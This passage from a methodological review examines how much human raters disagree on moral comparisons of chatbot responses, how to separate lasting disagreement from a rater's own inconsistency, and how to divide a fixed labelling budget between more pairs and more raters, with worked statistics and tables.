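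These raters were interpreting other people's moral language. Two people may disagree about whether a tweet appeals to loyalty but have the same view of its subject. They may also agree that it appeals to loyalty when only one of them finds the appeal repellent. A single label would have recorded one person's reading of the tweet, which is weak evidence of what that person would want from a chatbot.

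### Why an average of these results would mean little

| Study | Items | Raters per item | Question | Main result | What one vote would record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafiei and colleagues | 100 dilemmas | 3 | Which action to take | Disagreement rate 0.32 to 0.34* | One action |
| Li and colleagues | 150 requests | 100 | How harmful, from 0 to 100 | Widest spread in the middle and upper-middle levels | One number |
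| Collective-alignment follow-up | 140 prompts, three responses each | Varies | Order of preference | Disagreement rate about 0.4* | One ranking |
| Community Alignment, shared prompts | 2,582 prompts, four responses each | At least 10 | Favourite response | No rate in the main text | One favourite |
| *STABLEVAL* on ConvAbuse | 2,894 responses | 3.3 on average | Is this abusive? | Disagreement rate 0.16* | One abuse label |
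| Ren and colleagues | 35,108 tweets | 3 to 8 | Which moral values the tweet expresses | Low to moderate agreement | One reading of the tweet |

*Calculated from published figures.

The three calculated rates average about 0.30, but this average does not describe any real population of items. Shafiei and colleagues started from dilemmas, OpenAI from questions it considered subjective, and ConvAbuse from chatbot conversations. Adding another thousand ordinary conversations would lower the average and adding another thousand dilemmas would raise it, without any change in people's moral views.

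The studies also used different raters. Li and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, OpenAI recruited from 19 countries for its first study, and eight people produced all the ConvAbuse labels. A high disagreement rate in one study could come from its questions, its raters or its answer format, and no study in the table varied these separately.

Even when two papers report the same type of result, their figures may not convert to a disagreement rate in the same way. If a paper reports that 75% of raters chose one response in a pair, the disagreement rate for that pair is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. If it reports that majorities averaged 75% over many pairs, 0.375 is only the maximum, because the splits may vary from pair to pair. To calculate the actual rate, an analyst needs the split on each pair or a direct count of how often two raters disagreed.

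### Differences between groups and within them

Most of the evidence suggests that recruiting a few people from each demographic group would miss the larger part of the disagreement, because that part does not follow demographic lines.

Suppose half the rater population is religious. On the dying-parent pair, 80% of religious raters and 60% of the others prefer telling the truth, so overall support is 70%.

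| Two raters drawn from | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| The religious group | 0.32 |
| The non-religious group | 0.48 |
| One from each group | 0.44 |
| The whole population | 0.42 |

Two people from different groups disagree only slightly more often than two people drawn from the whole population. Group membership accounts for about 5% of the variation in votes, even though most people would see a 20-point gap in support between groups as large.

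Similarly, in Li and colleagues' harm ratings, demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for interactions between traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27%. Ratings were higher among participants who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often, and lower among those who were more educated, male or politically liberal.

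The researchers call the influence of traits small but systematic, and they are right that a small percentage can matter. On a yes-or-no question with a 70/30 split, 2.3% of the variation corresponds to a gap of about 14 points between two equal groups. Their statistical tests are less convincing because the model that tested traits accounted for variation shared by ratings of the same request, but not for variation shared by ratings from the same person. Each person supplied 150 ratings. Since traits varied across only 100 people, treating the 15,000 ratings this way makes the evidence for any one trait look stronger than it is.

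The 15,000-person survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found most variation within countries. The distributions on its two value scales were similar across countries. The researchers suggest this may be because their prompts were everyday requests for travel tips and blog headlines, while the international poll behind the scales covers subjects such as God, abortion and homosexuality.

That similarity depends partly on which choices the researchers counted. Their main analysis excludes all choices of the default Llama response, because including it would have given secular and self-expression values more options than their opposites. Participants in the United States chose the default 61% of the time, compared with 35% in India. If every prompt split in those proportions, two Americans would differ over whether to take the default 48% of the time, and an American and an Indian would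 differ 53% of the time. The largest gap between countries therefore adds only a few percentage points to the disagreement rate, and it may reflect style or translation more than values.

The group a rater belongs to could matter more on charged subjects. Davani and colleagues reported substantial regional differences in what D3CODE's raters found offensive, and linked those differences to individual moral values. A project that recruits in one country therefore can't assume that its contested pairs would be equally contested elsewhere.

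Individual patterns seem to explain more than demographic ones. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ratings for 100 requests and had it predict each person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 25 points on the 100-point scale when the examples showed the average rating, and by about 20 when they showed that person's own ratings. Some of the improvement may come from learning that a person gives high numbers to everything, a habit that would not affect a comparison between two responses.

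Ren and colleagues obtained a similar improvement on the tweets. A standard classifier scored 62.6 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed labels against false alarms. Adding a separate layer for each rater raised the score to 72.8. The two largest gains were for purity and authority, where raters agreed less than on care or fairness. This suggests that part of the disagreement came from consistent differences between people. However, different groups of raters had labelled different tweets, so a rater's identity may also have given the model information about the batch.

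A demographically balanced pool does not remove the need for repeated labelling. Balance helps the project estimate the right support share, but one woman, one Indian or one religious person still cannot reliably represent the rest of their group.

### How much a training set might be missing

A disagreement rate of about 0.30 to 0.40 is a reasonable planning assumption for response pairs that researchers select because they expect moral disagreement. The lower part of that range comes mainly from the dilemmas, and the upper part from the rough calculation on OpenAI's follow-up. Individual pairs can fall anywhere from 0 to 0.50, and a set of unusually divisive pairs could average more than 0.40.

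At a rate of 0.35, if every pair splits in the same proportion, about 23% of single votes record the minority's choice.

The effect on a whole training set depends mostly on how many of its pairs are moral comparisons. The table shows, for a dataset of 10,000 pairs, how many moral pairs would have a recorded vote that a second rater would disagree with. The shares of moral pairs are assumptions.

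| Share of pairs that are moral comparisons | Disagreement rate 0.30 | Disagreement rate 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 40 |
| 5% | 150 | 200 |
| 20% | 600 | 800 |

The share could easily differ this much between real datasets, because a general dataset of coding help and summaries will contain far fewer moral comparisons than one built around harmful requests.

A designer should not apply the range to every pair of responses to a moral prompt either. In the studies behind it, people chose between different actions or between responses written to differ somewhat, while two responses from an ordinary model may give the same advice.

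Higher disagreement on moral comparisons would barely change a dataset's overall disagreement rate. Suppose 5% of pairs are moral comparisons with a disagreement rate of 0.35 and the other 95% have a rate of 0.27. The overall rate is then 0.274, and the difference from 0.27 is well within the margin of error of most relabelling studies. A project would learn more about its own dataset from a separate sample of even 250 moral comparisons, with two new votes on each, than from any of the published studies.

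## Telling lasting disagreement from a rater's own inconsistency

Two votes on the same pair show whether two people chose differently, but not why. On the dying-parent pair, the two raters may hold different values. One may be wavering and might choose the other response next week. Or one may have had no preference and picked a response only because the page required a choice.

*Lasting disagreement* means differences between raters that remain when a project asks the same raters again. *Rater inconsistency* means that one rater gives different votes on the same pair at different times. Extra votes average out inconsistency, but they don't remove a conflict of values, which the dataset should record. If many raters have no preference, the project should let them say so.

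### Four populations with the same votes

In their 2026 workshop paper, Saravanan and colleagues assume that each rater has a stable tendency on each pair. On any one occasion, the rater prefers the first response, prefers the second, or gives neither answer, which covers ties, refusals and responses the rater cannot compare. When raters must choose a response, those without a preference pick either one with equal probability.

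A preference for the first response scores 1, a preference for the second scores −1, and "neither" scores 0. A rater's *lean* is their average score over many occasions. Three numbers describe each pair. The average preference, μ, is the mean lean across raters. It equals 2p − 1, where p is the support share, so a support share of 70% gives μ = 0.4. Lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance of the lean across raters. The non-binary share, α, is the share of answers that would be "neither" if the page allowed it.

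All four of these populations would split 70/30 on the dying-parent pair if the page forced a choice:

| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater changes their vote | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B | 42% | 0% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 40% always pick A and 60% never have a preference | 42% | 30% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
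| Every rater prefers A 40% of the time and has no preference otherwise | 42% | 42% | 0 | 0.60 |

If a million raters each cast one forced vote, the results would look the same in every row. Saravanan and colleagues prove that without a record of which votes came from the same person, forced votes on a pair reveal only μ. On this pair, α could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 − α.

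Asking the same raters twice reveals τ, because people with firm views repeat their votes more reliably than people who waver. It doesn't show whether those who change their votes are torn or indifferent. Offering a "neither" option reveals α, but not whether the people who do choose would choose the same way again. A project therefore needs both repeated questions and a "neither" option to find all three numbers. The non-binary share can be large. When Dsouza and Kovatchev's students relabelled HH-RLHF pairs, a fifth of their answers were "no preference".

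The assumption that undecided raters pick at random matters, because if they always choose the more cautious response instead, they will repeat that vote and look like firm supporters of caution. Shuffling the order of the responses won't correct for this, though it does correct for a habit of picking whichever comes first.

The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data. They simulated pairs that were mostly noisy, mostly split by lasting disagreement, or mostly without a preference, with 512 single votes on each. A rule that used only those votes did little better than chance at identifying the kind of pair. Adding both repeats and "neither" answers, up to 64 of each, made the rule reliable for all three kinds. The simulated raters followed the model's assumptions, so the test confirms the algebra but does not show that people behave this way. Few projects could collect hundreds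 of votes on each pair, but the relation between τ and the two disagreement rates also holds for averages over many pairs.

### Subtracting one disagreement rate from the other

Score forced votes as 1 for the first response and −1 for the second. The product of two votes is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so

chance that two votes differ = (1 − average product) / 2

Two different raters vote independently, so the average product of their votes is μ². For two votes by one rater, the average product is the square of that rater's lean. Averaged over raters, this is μ² + τ, because a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Therefore

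disagreement between raters = (1 − μ²) / 2

disagreement within raters = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

and the first rate minus the second is τ/2.

Suppose two raters disagree on 35% of a project's moral comparisons, the middle of the range suggested earlier for planning, and raters change their vote 18% of the time when they see the same pair again. The difference is 0.17, so τ = 0.34. If raters never changed their votes, τ would be 0.70, the maximum at that disagreement rate. So slightly less than half of the disagreement is lasting, and the rest would appear even if each rater were compared only with themselves.

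Because τ is twice the difference, its margin of error is twice the difference's margin of error. With 1,000 independent comparisons for each rate, τ would be 0.34 ± 0.08. With 200 for each, it would be 0.34 ± 0.17, which would still show some lasting disagreement but not how much.

Both rates must come from the same pairs, the same kind of raters and the same answer options. A project that repeats only its hardest pairs, then compares raters' self-inconsistency on them with the average disagreement between raters over the whole dataset, could get a negative τ. If raters can answer with a tie, the analyst can score it as 0, and τ is then the average product of two answers by the same rater minus the average product of two answers by different raters.

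Another way to calculate τ is to estimate μ from the votes and square it, but this underestimates τ when there are few votes. With ten votes on a 70/30 pair, the estimate is too low by 0.084 on average. Directly comparing votes from different raters avoids this problem.

A high τ shows that people differ consistently, but not that they differ about values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each could apply their reading consistently for months. On the dying-parent pair, some raters might judge the advice and others the tone, and the result would show up as lasting disagreement in repeat ratings. To find out whether raters differ about values, the project has to ask them how they understood the question.

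### Repeated choices about who gets a kidney

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on whether people repeat their moral choices. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependents and their time on the waiting list. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 cases in each. Six of the cases appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered.

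The larger of the paper's two experiments has usable data from 52 people, who saw each repeated case twice per session. On three cases that the researchers expected to be easy, over 99% of choices went to the same patient, and participants almost never changed their answers. On three cases designed to divide people, participants went against their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time.

The paper's abstract gives a rate of 10% to 18% for controversial cases. But in the four cases that met the paper's definition of controversial, including one from the smaller experiment, the rate was about 10% to 14%.

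These percentages measure how often a person departs from their usual answer, not how often two of their answers differ. Someone who chooses the same patient in eight sessions out of ten departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of their answers differ, or 36%. The table converts the published averages and standard deviations for the three divisive cases into comparable rates, assuming each participant answered 20 times.

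| Split of all choices | Two different people disagree | Two answers from one person differ | τ | Maximum τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63/37 | 46.5% | 21.5% | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 53/47 | 49.8% | 20.4% | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 72/28 | 40.4% | 18.0% | 0.45 | 0.81 |

By this calculation, between 54% and 59% of the disagreement was lasting. Some participants answered fewer than 20 times, which would make the true share slightly lower. The sample was small and mostly American, the participants had no personal stake in the decisions, and three cases cannot represent moral questions in general. Boerstler and colleagues did not calculate τ, but their results are among the few published on real moral choices from which it can be calculated.

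Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. When asked to confirm each choice, participants reversed it in fewer than 2% of the repeated cases. Excluding quick answers did not raise stability. In all three divisive cases, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, by an average of 1.4 to 4.6 seconds. The researchers also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, based on all of that person's choices. People changed their answers more often when the two patients scored similarly under those weights.

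Some participants may therefore have been indifferent, and the study gave them no way to say so. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) examined indecision in the same kind of kidney choice and noted that earlier research on such choices had considered only strict preferences.

### Changing one's mind over several sessions

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment. Of the 1,227 participants who passed every attention check, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions. They departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They did so more often when the case was difficult for them, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to decide.

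The researchers also fitted a simple predictive model to each participant's answers in each session. If people only wavered around a fixed view, the agreement between two sessions' models should not depend on how far apart the sessions were. Agreement fell slightly as the gap grew, with a correlation of −0.12. For the least stable participants, a model trained on one session usually made more errors the further ahead it predicted. Random wavering alone would not produce this pattern, so some of these participants had apparently changed how they decided.

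Of the 404 participants, 196 gradually based their choices on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have become tired and stopped reading everything. A project would want to keep the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone, even over several sessions, and need people's reasons as well.

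### Inconsistent ratings in PluriHarms and PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues make the broadest case that human feedback contains unstable answers. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not hold or formed opinions only when asked. Their evidence from AI datasets is more limited, because few of those datasets record the same person answering the same question twice.

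In PluriHarms, the set of harm ratings described earlier, nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers looked for similar requests and found seven pairs, three of which they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings of an equivalent pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. That looks like a mistake or a misunderstanding, but smaller gaps could reflect real differences in wording.

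The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm on about 28 of the dataset's 150 requests (18.6%).

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases judgments towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the whole scale. In its overall count, the paper also treats any gap of 15 points between similar requests as an inconsistency, although the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. A rater who noticed the difference could therefore count as inconsistent. The 18.6% shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but not that the remaining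 raters were more accurate.

The evidence from PRISM is 44 cases in which a person scored an identical response to an identical prompt more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. However, the researchers selected these cases from pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so they cannot show how common inconsistency is.

They attributed 25 of the cases to people having no real opinion. One person, for example, scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They attributed another 14 to people forming an opinion on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and later as 54. PRISM's raters could score several responses at once, so some of these scores may have changed because the alternatives did. A person can also give a response a lower score later and still prefer it to the same alternative.

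### How much moral disagreement is noise

A sceptic could argue that repeated labelling mostly measures noise. If people often contradict their own earlier answers, two people will sometimes disagree even if they have the same values.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives this argument some support. Ten people compared chatbot responses to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times on 51 of 75 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

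The other 32% were not all reversals, because participants could also call the responses about the same. The questions were not chosen for moral content, and each participant judged responses to their own questions, so the study could not measure how often different raters disagreed about the same pair. It shows that a rater's inconsistency can be large for ordinary chatbot responses, but not how much disagreement is lasting.

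Disagreement between raters can be nearly all inconsistency, as it was in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), where people sorted camera images into categories by how much cloud hid the view. Any two people gave different labels 53% of the time. When the study's main labeller relabelled 232 images after three months, 54% of the labels changed. People therefore disagreed with one another about as often as one of them disagreed with their own earlier labels, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different images and only one person relabelled.

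The kidney choices follow a different pattern. People disagreed with each other about twice as often as they disagreed with themselves, so inconsistency explains a good part of the disagreement but not most of it. Another result from the same study seems to fit the sceptic's view better, but it understates how consistent people were. Models trained on separate sessions from the same person made the same prediction on about 80% of possible cases, compared with 73% for models of two different people. The models of different people were less noisy because they used data from every session. When the researchers simulated a person who followed fixed rules perfectly, models from separate sessions still agreed only 89% of the time.

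Stable differences between raters can also cause disagreement outside moral questions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed a dataset in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the disagreement came from stable differences, such as how strict each rater was.

We can reasonably expect a substantial part of moral disagreement, perhaps nearly half, to be noise. If the kidney results carried over to response pairs, a disagreement rate of 0.30 to 0.40 would include about 0.16 to 0.24 of lasting disagreement. This is a large assumption, because no published study appears to have measured both disagreement between raters and raters' own inconsistency on moral comparisons of chatbot responses. Long responses also give people more reasons to waver than a short list of patient details does.

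A rater's inconsistency is only partly error. A person who advises honesty on six days out of ten may find the question hard. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing one response 75% of the time can express a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be sensible. For the dying-parent pair, such wavering would be useful information about the question.

### What a repeat assumes

The rule for τ assumes that a rater's two votes on a pair are linked only by the rater's underlying view. Memory breaks this assumption. Suppose raters in the earlier example would change 18% of their votes if they judged each pair afresh, but they remember half the pairs and repeat those answers. The project would see changes on only 9% of pairs and calculate a τ of 0.52 instead of 0.34.

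Real changes of mind have the opposite effect. Suppose nobody remembers their first answer, but one rater in ten has completely reversed their view by the second session. The rate of changed votes rises from 18% to about 24%, and τ falls to 0.21. The calculation then counts part of the raters' real disagreement in the first session as inconsistency.

After a longer wait before a repeat, raters are less likely to remember their first answer but more likely to have changed their minds. Projects can also make repeats harder to recognise. The kidney studies spread six repeated cases through sessions of 60 comparisons and changed the layout each time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which had people rate how similar two responses were, repeated pairs after a long delay and reversed the order of the responses. People may still recognise a chatbot's answer about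 a dying parent more easily than a list of ages and waiting times.

A project can check for both problems by repeating some pairs later in the same session and others several days later. If raters change their votes more often after several days, they may be forgetting their first answers or changing their minds, and the project should not treat either rate as pure inconsistency. Matching rates offer some reassurance, although the two effects could cancel out.

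The people who return may not be typical either. Only a third of the eligible participants in the larger kidney study completed three sessions. If the people who dropped out were less consistent, the study understated the original group's inconsistency, and using its results would overstate τ for that group.

### Whether to remove inconsistent raters

Removing raters who change their answers can distort a dataset even when every rater is honest and careful. In the population above, 40% always prefer A and 60% have no preference. If each person votes twice, half of the undecided people will change their vote by chance. If the project drops them, 70 of every 100 raters remain: the 40 who prefer A, 15 undecided people who happened to choose A twice, and 15 who chose B twice. A's share of the votes rises from 70% to 79%, although nobody's view has changed.

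The kidney studies suggest that such a rule would also remove some of the more thoughtful raters, since changes were more common among people who weighed more features and took longer. A rater who always picks the longer response, however, would pass with a perfect score. The unstable group probably includes some careless people too, because in the larger study, people whose answers and decision models both shifted took less time than those whose answers alone shifted.

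Screening raters by background would not solve this. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. They also found inconsistency among people who passed attention checks. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

A safer rule is to test consistency on questions with a clear answer. In the kidney study, almost everyone repeated their choices on the easy cases, so a person who kept changing their mind on those would stand out. A project could use similarly clear response pairs to find careless raters, and leave moral comparisons out of the test.

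Another option is a statistical model such as the one in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), which uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. In a test on synthetic data where the groups differed, it recovered the correct labels better than traditional methods of combining votes. It may help less on moral comparisons, where most of the measured disagreement has been within demographic groups. A project that removes raters by any method should keep their votes and publish its results with and without them.

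## Dividing a fixed number of votes between more pairs and more raters

A project's *vote budget* is the total number of votes it can pay for. With 12,000 votes, it could ask one person about each of 12,000 pairs, or 96 people about each of 125 pairs. If every pair gets the same number of votes, the budget B is the number of pairs, N, times the number of raters per pair, K.

The best division depends on the quantity being estimated. One vote per pair is best for estimating an average over many pairs. Estimating the disagreement rate requires at least two votes on the same pair, and estimating the support share of any particular pair requires dozens.

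### Why single votes are best for an average

Suppose researchers want to know how often people favour telling dying relatives a painful truth. Every pair contrasts a response that advises telling with one that advises silence, and the analyst lists the telling response first. In half the prompts, the relative has asked not to be told, and 10% of raters favour telling. In the other half, the relative has not asked this, and 70% of raters favour telling. The average support share is therefore 40%.

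The project's estimate is the share of all votes that go to telling. It can be wrong because the project happened to draw unusual pairs, or because it drew unusual raters for them. Var(p) is again the variance of the support share across pairs, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of one vote on a given pair. Then

variance of the estimate = Var(p)/N + W/(NK)

Since N = B/K, this equals

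(K × Var(p) + W) / B

With B fixed, raising K increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so one vote per pair is best unless every pair has the same support share, in which case the division makes no difference. Unlike another vote on an old pair, a vote on a new pair samples a new question as well as a new rater.

In the example, Var(p) is 0.09 and W is 0.15. The variance is 0.24/B with one vote per pair and 0.42/B with three, so a project that collects three votes per pair needs 75% more votes for the same precision. With one vote per pair, the project can calculate its margin of error without knowing Var(p), because Var(p) + W always equals p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average support share.

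The calculation leaves out the cost of preparing new pairs. If preparing a pair costs c times as much as a vote, the best number of raters per pair is about √(c × W / Var(p)), or one if the formula gives less than one. In the example, if people write the prompts and each pair costs as much as five votes, the formula gives 2.9, so the project should collect three votes per pair. When a language model writes the prompts and responses, c is probably close to zero.

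### What two, three or 96 votes add

If a response pair gets K votes and X of them are for the first response, the share of vote pairs that differ is 2X(K − X) / (K(K − 1)). Averaging this share over response pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the disagreement rate. The formula divides by zero when K is 1, so each response pair needs at least two votes.

Measuring disagreement requires at least two votes per pair, but more are sometimes better. Two votes allow one comparison between raters and three votes allow three, so a budget of 12,000 votes yields 6,000 comparisons with two votes per pair and 12,000 with three. Comparisons that share a vote are partly redundant, but in the example the third vote still reduces the margin of error on the disagreement rate from 1.2 percentage points to 1.0. The margin stays near 1.0 up to about ten votes per pair, then grows because the budget covers fewer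 pairs.

Estimating one pair's support share takes many more votes. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/K), which is widest when raters split evenly. To get within 10 points at p = 0.5, a project needs

K = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 96

A 70/30 pair needs only 81 raters, but the split isn't known in advance. Estimating the split to within 5 points takes about 384 raters. Even 96 raters often won't settle a close question. On a 55/45 pair, a majority of them would prefer the less popular response about 16% of the time.

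### One budget of 12,000 votes, divided four ways

The table applies these formulas to the example. The last column shows how often the label would contradict the population's majority on a pair that splits 70/30.

| Pairs × raters | Margin on average support | Margin on disagreement rate | What it shows about one pair | Label contradicts a 70% majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 × 1 | ±0.9 points | No estimate | One person's choice | 30% |
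| 6,000 × 2 | ±1.0 points | ±1.2 points | Whether two people differed | 30% |
| 4,000 × 3 | ±1.2 points | ±1.0 points | A rough indication | 21.6% |
| 125 × 96 | ±5.3 points | ±2.2 points | Support share to within 10 points | Almost never |

Collecting one vote on each of 12,000 pairs covers the most questions and gives the most precise average, but it doesn't directly measure disagreement between raters. A reward model can learn from similar pairs, with the limitations described earlier.

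Going from one vote per pair to two makes the average only slightly less precise and lets the project measure the disagreement rate, but it does not make the labels more reliable. On a 70/30 pair, both raters side with the minority 9% of the time. They differ 42% of the time, and if the project breaks ties at random, the minority wins half of those. The minority therefore wins 30% of the time, the same as with one vote.

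If raters split 70/30 on every pair, the majority of three votes will differ from the overall majority 21.6% of the time. All three raters dissent in 2.7% of cases, and exactly two do in 18.9%. Collecting three votes per pair also reduces the number of labels from 12,000 to 4,000. Single votes would produce about 8,400 labels that match the overall majority and 3,600 that don't, compared with about 3,136 and 864 for three votes per pair.

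Collecting 96 votes per pair shows, with some confidence, which of the project's 125 pairs divide people. If people split 70/30 on a pair, the majority label would be wrong less than once in 40,000 times. However, 125 pairs may leave out whole areas of moral disagreement, and the margin of error on average support is six times as wide as with one vote per pair.

### Training on more items with noisier labels

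Researchers first studied this trade-off for tasks where each item was supposed to have one correct label. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports that Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis found in 2008 that some decision-tree learners did better with many labels per item than with one when the labels were very noisy. In 2016 and 2018, Khetan and several co-authors estimated how reliable each rater was. According to *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021), they found that single labels beat repeated ones once raters were accurate enough. On a moral comparison, such reliability estimates could wrongly mark a rater with minority views as unreliable.

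Chen and colleagues tested this directly with a fixed total of 12,000 labels. Using four datasets that already had several labels per item, they trained models either on 12,000 items with one randomly chosen label each or on 4,000 items with the majority label of three. They tested the models against gold labels, which either came with the dataset or were set by majority vote. The scores below are averages over three models, or two for question answering.

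| Task | 12,000 items, one label | 4,000 items, majority of three | 12,000 items, gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| Classifying sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Answering questions about news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 30.1 |

Single labels gave higher scores in all 11 combinations of model and task. The question-answering scores varied a lot between runs, so that gap alone would be weak evidence, but the consistency across combinations is convincing. Gold labels for all 12,000 items (last column) raised scores by only 0.5 to 1.5 points over single labels, and collecting them would take three to five times the budget.

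The models date from 2021 or earlier, and larger models trained in other ways might respond differently to noisy labels. The scoring is a more important limitation here. If 30% of people find a statement offensive, the gold label is "not offensive", and a model gets no credit for predicting the split.

### Comparing two models by the majority's choice

Dorner and Hardt studied evaluation instead of training. To find out which of two models more often gives the correct yes-or-no answer, a project can collect one label per item, or collect an odd number of labels per item and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt proved that, under certain assumptions, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better model once the budget is large enough. They also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception at smaller budgets.

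Suppose, as a simplification, that each label is correct 70% of the time, 20 percentage points above chance. The majority of three labels is correct 78.4% of the time, 28.4 points above chance, so combining labels strengthens the signal by a factor of 1.42. Using the same votes to label three times as many items once each reduces random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. Combining three labels can never strengthen the signal by more than a factor of 1.5, however accurate the labels are, so labeling more items is always better in this comparison.

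The theorem applies to moral comparisons only if the project treats the majority's choice as correct. Dorner and Hardt acknowledge this and define the target as the vote of the whole rater population. They agree that one label is not enough to understand disagreement, and they advise first collecting several labels for each item in a small sample to check whether the instructions and the choice of raters are sound.

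The theorem also needs labels to be at least as accurate on items where the better model is right as on those where the worse model is right. That can fail when some moral questions are much closer than others. Suppose two reward models pick different responses on 100 pairs:

| Pairs where the models differ | Model that picks the majority's choice | Votes expected to match model 1 | Votes expected to match model 2 |
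|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pairs that split 55/45 | Model 1 | 33 | 27 |
| 40 pairs that split 90/10 | Model 2 | 4 | 36 |
| All 100 | Model 1 on 60, model 2 on 40 | 37 | 63 |

Model 1 agrees with the majority more often, but model 2 comes out ahead when each pair gets a single vote. Collecting more single votes would only make the project more confident in that result. With enough votes on each pair, the project would see that model 1 matches the majority more often, but it might still prefer model 2, whose choices suit more people overall. Before it divides its budget, the project has to decide whether "better" means matching the majority more often or suiting more people overall.

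### Ranking translation systems

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) asked how to get the same ranking of translation systems when someone repeats an evaluation. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators rated each document. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and checked how often all the significant differences between systems in one study had the same direction in another.

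With the same total number of ratings, studies that rated each document once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice. A likely reason is that differences between raters largely cancelled out across documents. For English–Chinese, the rank correlation between two raters' orderings of the systems averaged 0.29 on single documents but 0.85 over all the documents both had rated. The ranking of models in MultiPref was stable for the same reason.

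Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not apply to less experienced raters or to very different tasks. They also note that a stable ranking isn't necessarily the true one, since the same bias could recur each time an evaluation is run.

For scores of individual translations, they cite a 2015 study by Graham and colleagues, which concluded that each item needs at least 15 ratings. That study used a different rating method and crowdworkers instead of professionals, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, one rating per item can be good advice for ranking systems, which depends on averages, even if scoring a particular translation takes 15.

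### Scoring predictions of how people split

The advice changes when a model has to predict the split instead of the winner. Suppose one reward model predicts that 70% of people will favour telling the dying parent the truth, and another predicts 95%. Both name the majority's choice, so a score that counts correct winners can't distinguish them. A project could instead measure the gap between each prediction and the observed share of votes. If the true support share is 70%, the average gaps would be:

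| Raters per pair | Gap for the model that predicts 70% | Gap for the model that predicts 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 points | 32 points |
| 2 | 29 points | 30 points |
| 3 | 21 points | 28 points |
| The whole population | 0 points | 25 points |

With one vote per pair, the observed share can only be 0% or 100%, and the overconfident model is usually closer to it than the accurate model. Adding more pairs would not correct this. With two votes per pair, the models score almost the same, and with three, the accurate model scores better. Using the squared differences described earlier avoids this problem.

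In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used simulations to study how such choices affect the best number of raters. They fitted distributions to existing human ratings and generated artificial raters from them. Model A's ratings came from the same distribution as the raters', and model B was a slightly distorted copy of A. They then tested which division of a fixed budget most reliably showed that A was better.

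Whether more raters or more items helped depended on the score. When they measured the distance between a model's average rating and the raters' average on each item, more raters per item helped, and up to 100 could be worthwhile. When they counted the items on which model A was closer than model B to the raters' average, more items helped. A small change in an item's average always changes the distance but rarely changes which model is closer, so extra raters improve the first score more than the second. With 1,000 items, the distance score still needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, for a statistically significant result.

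### The simulations in *Forest vs Tree*

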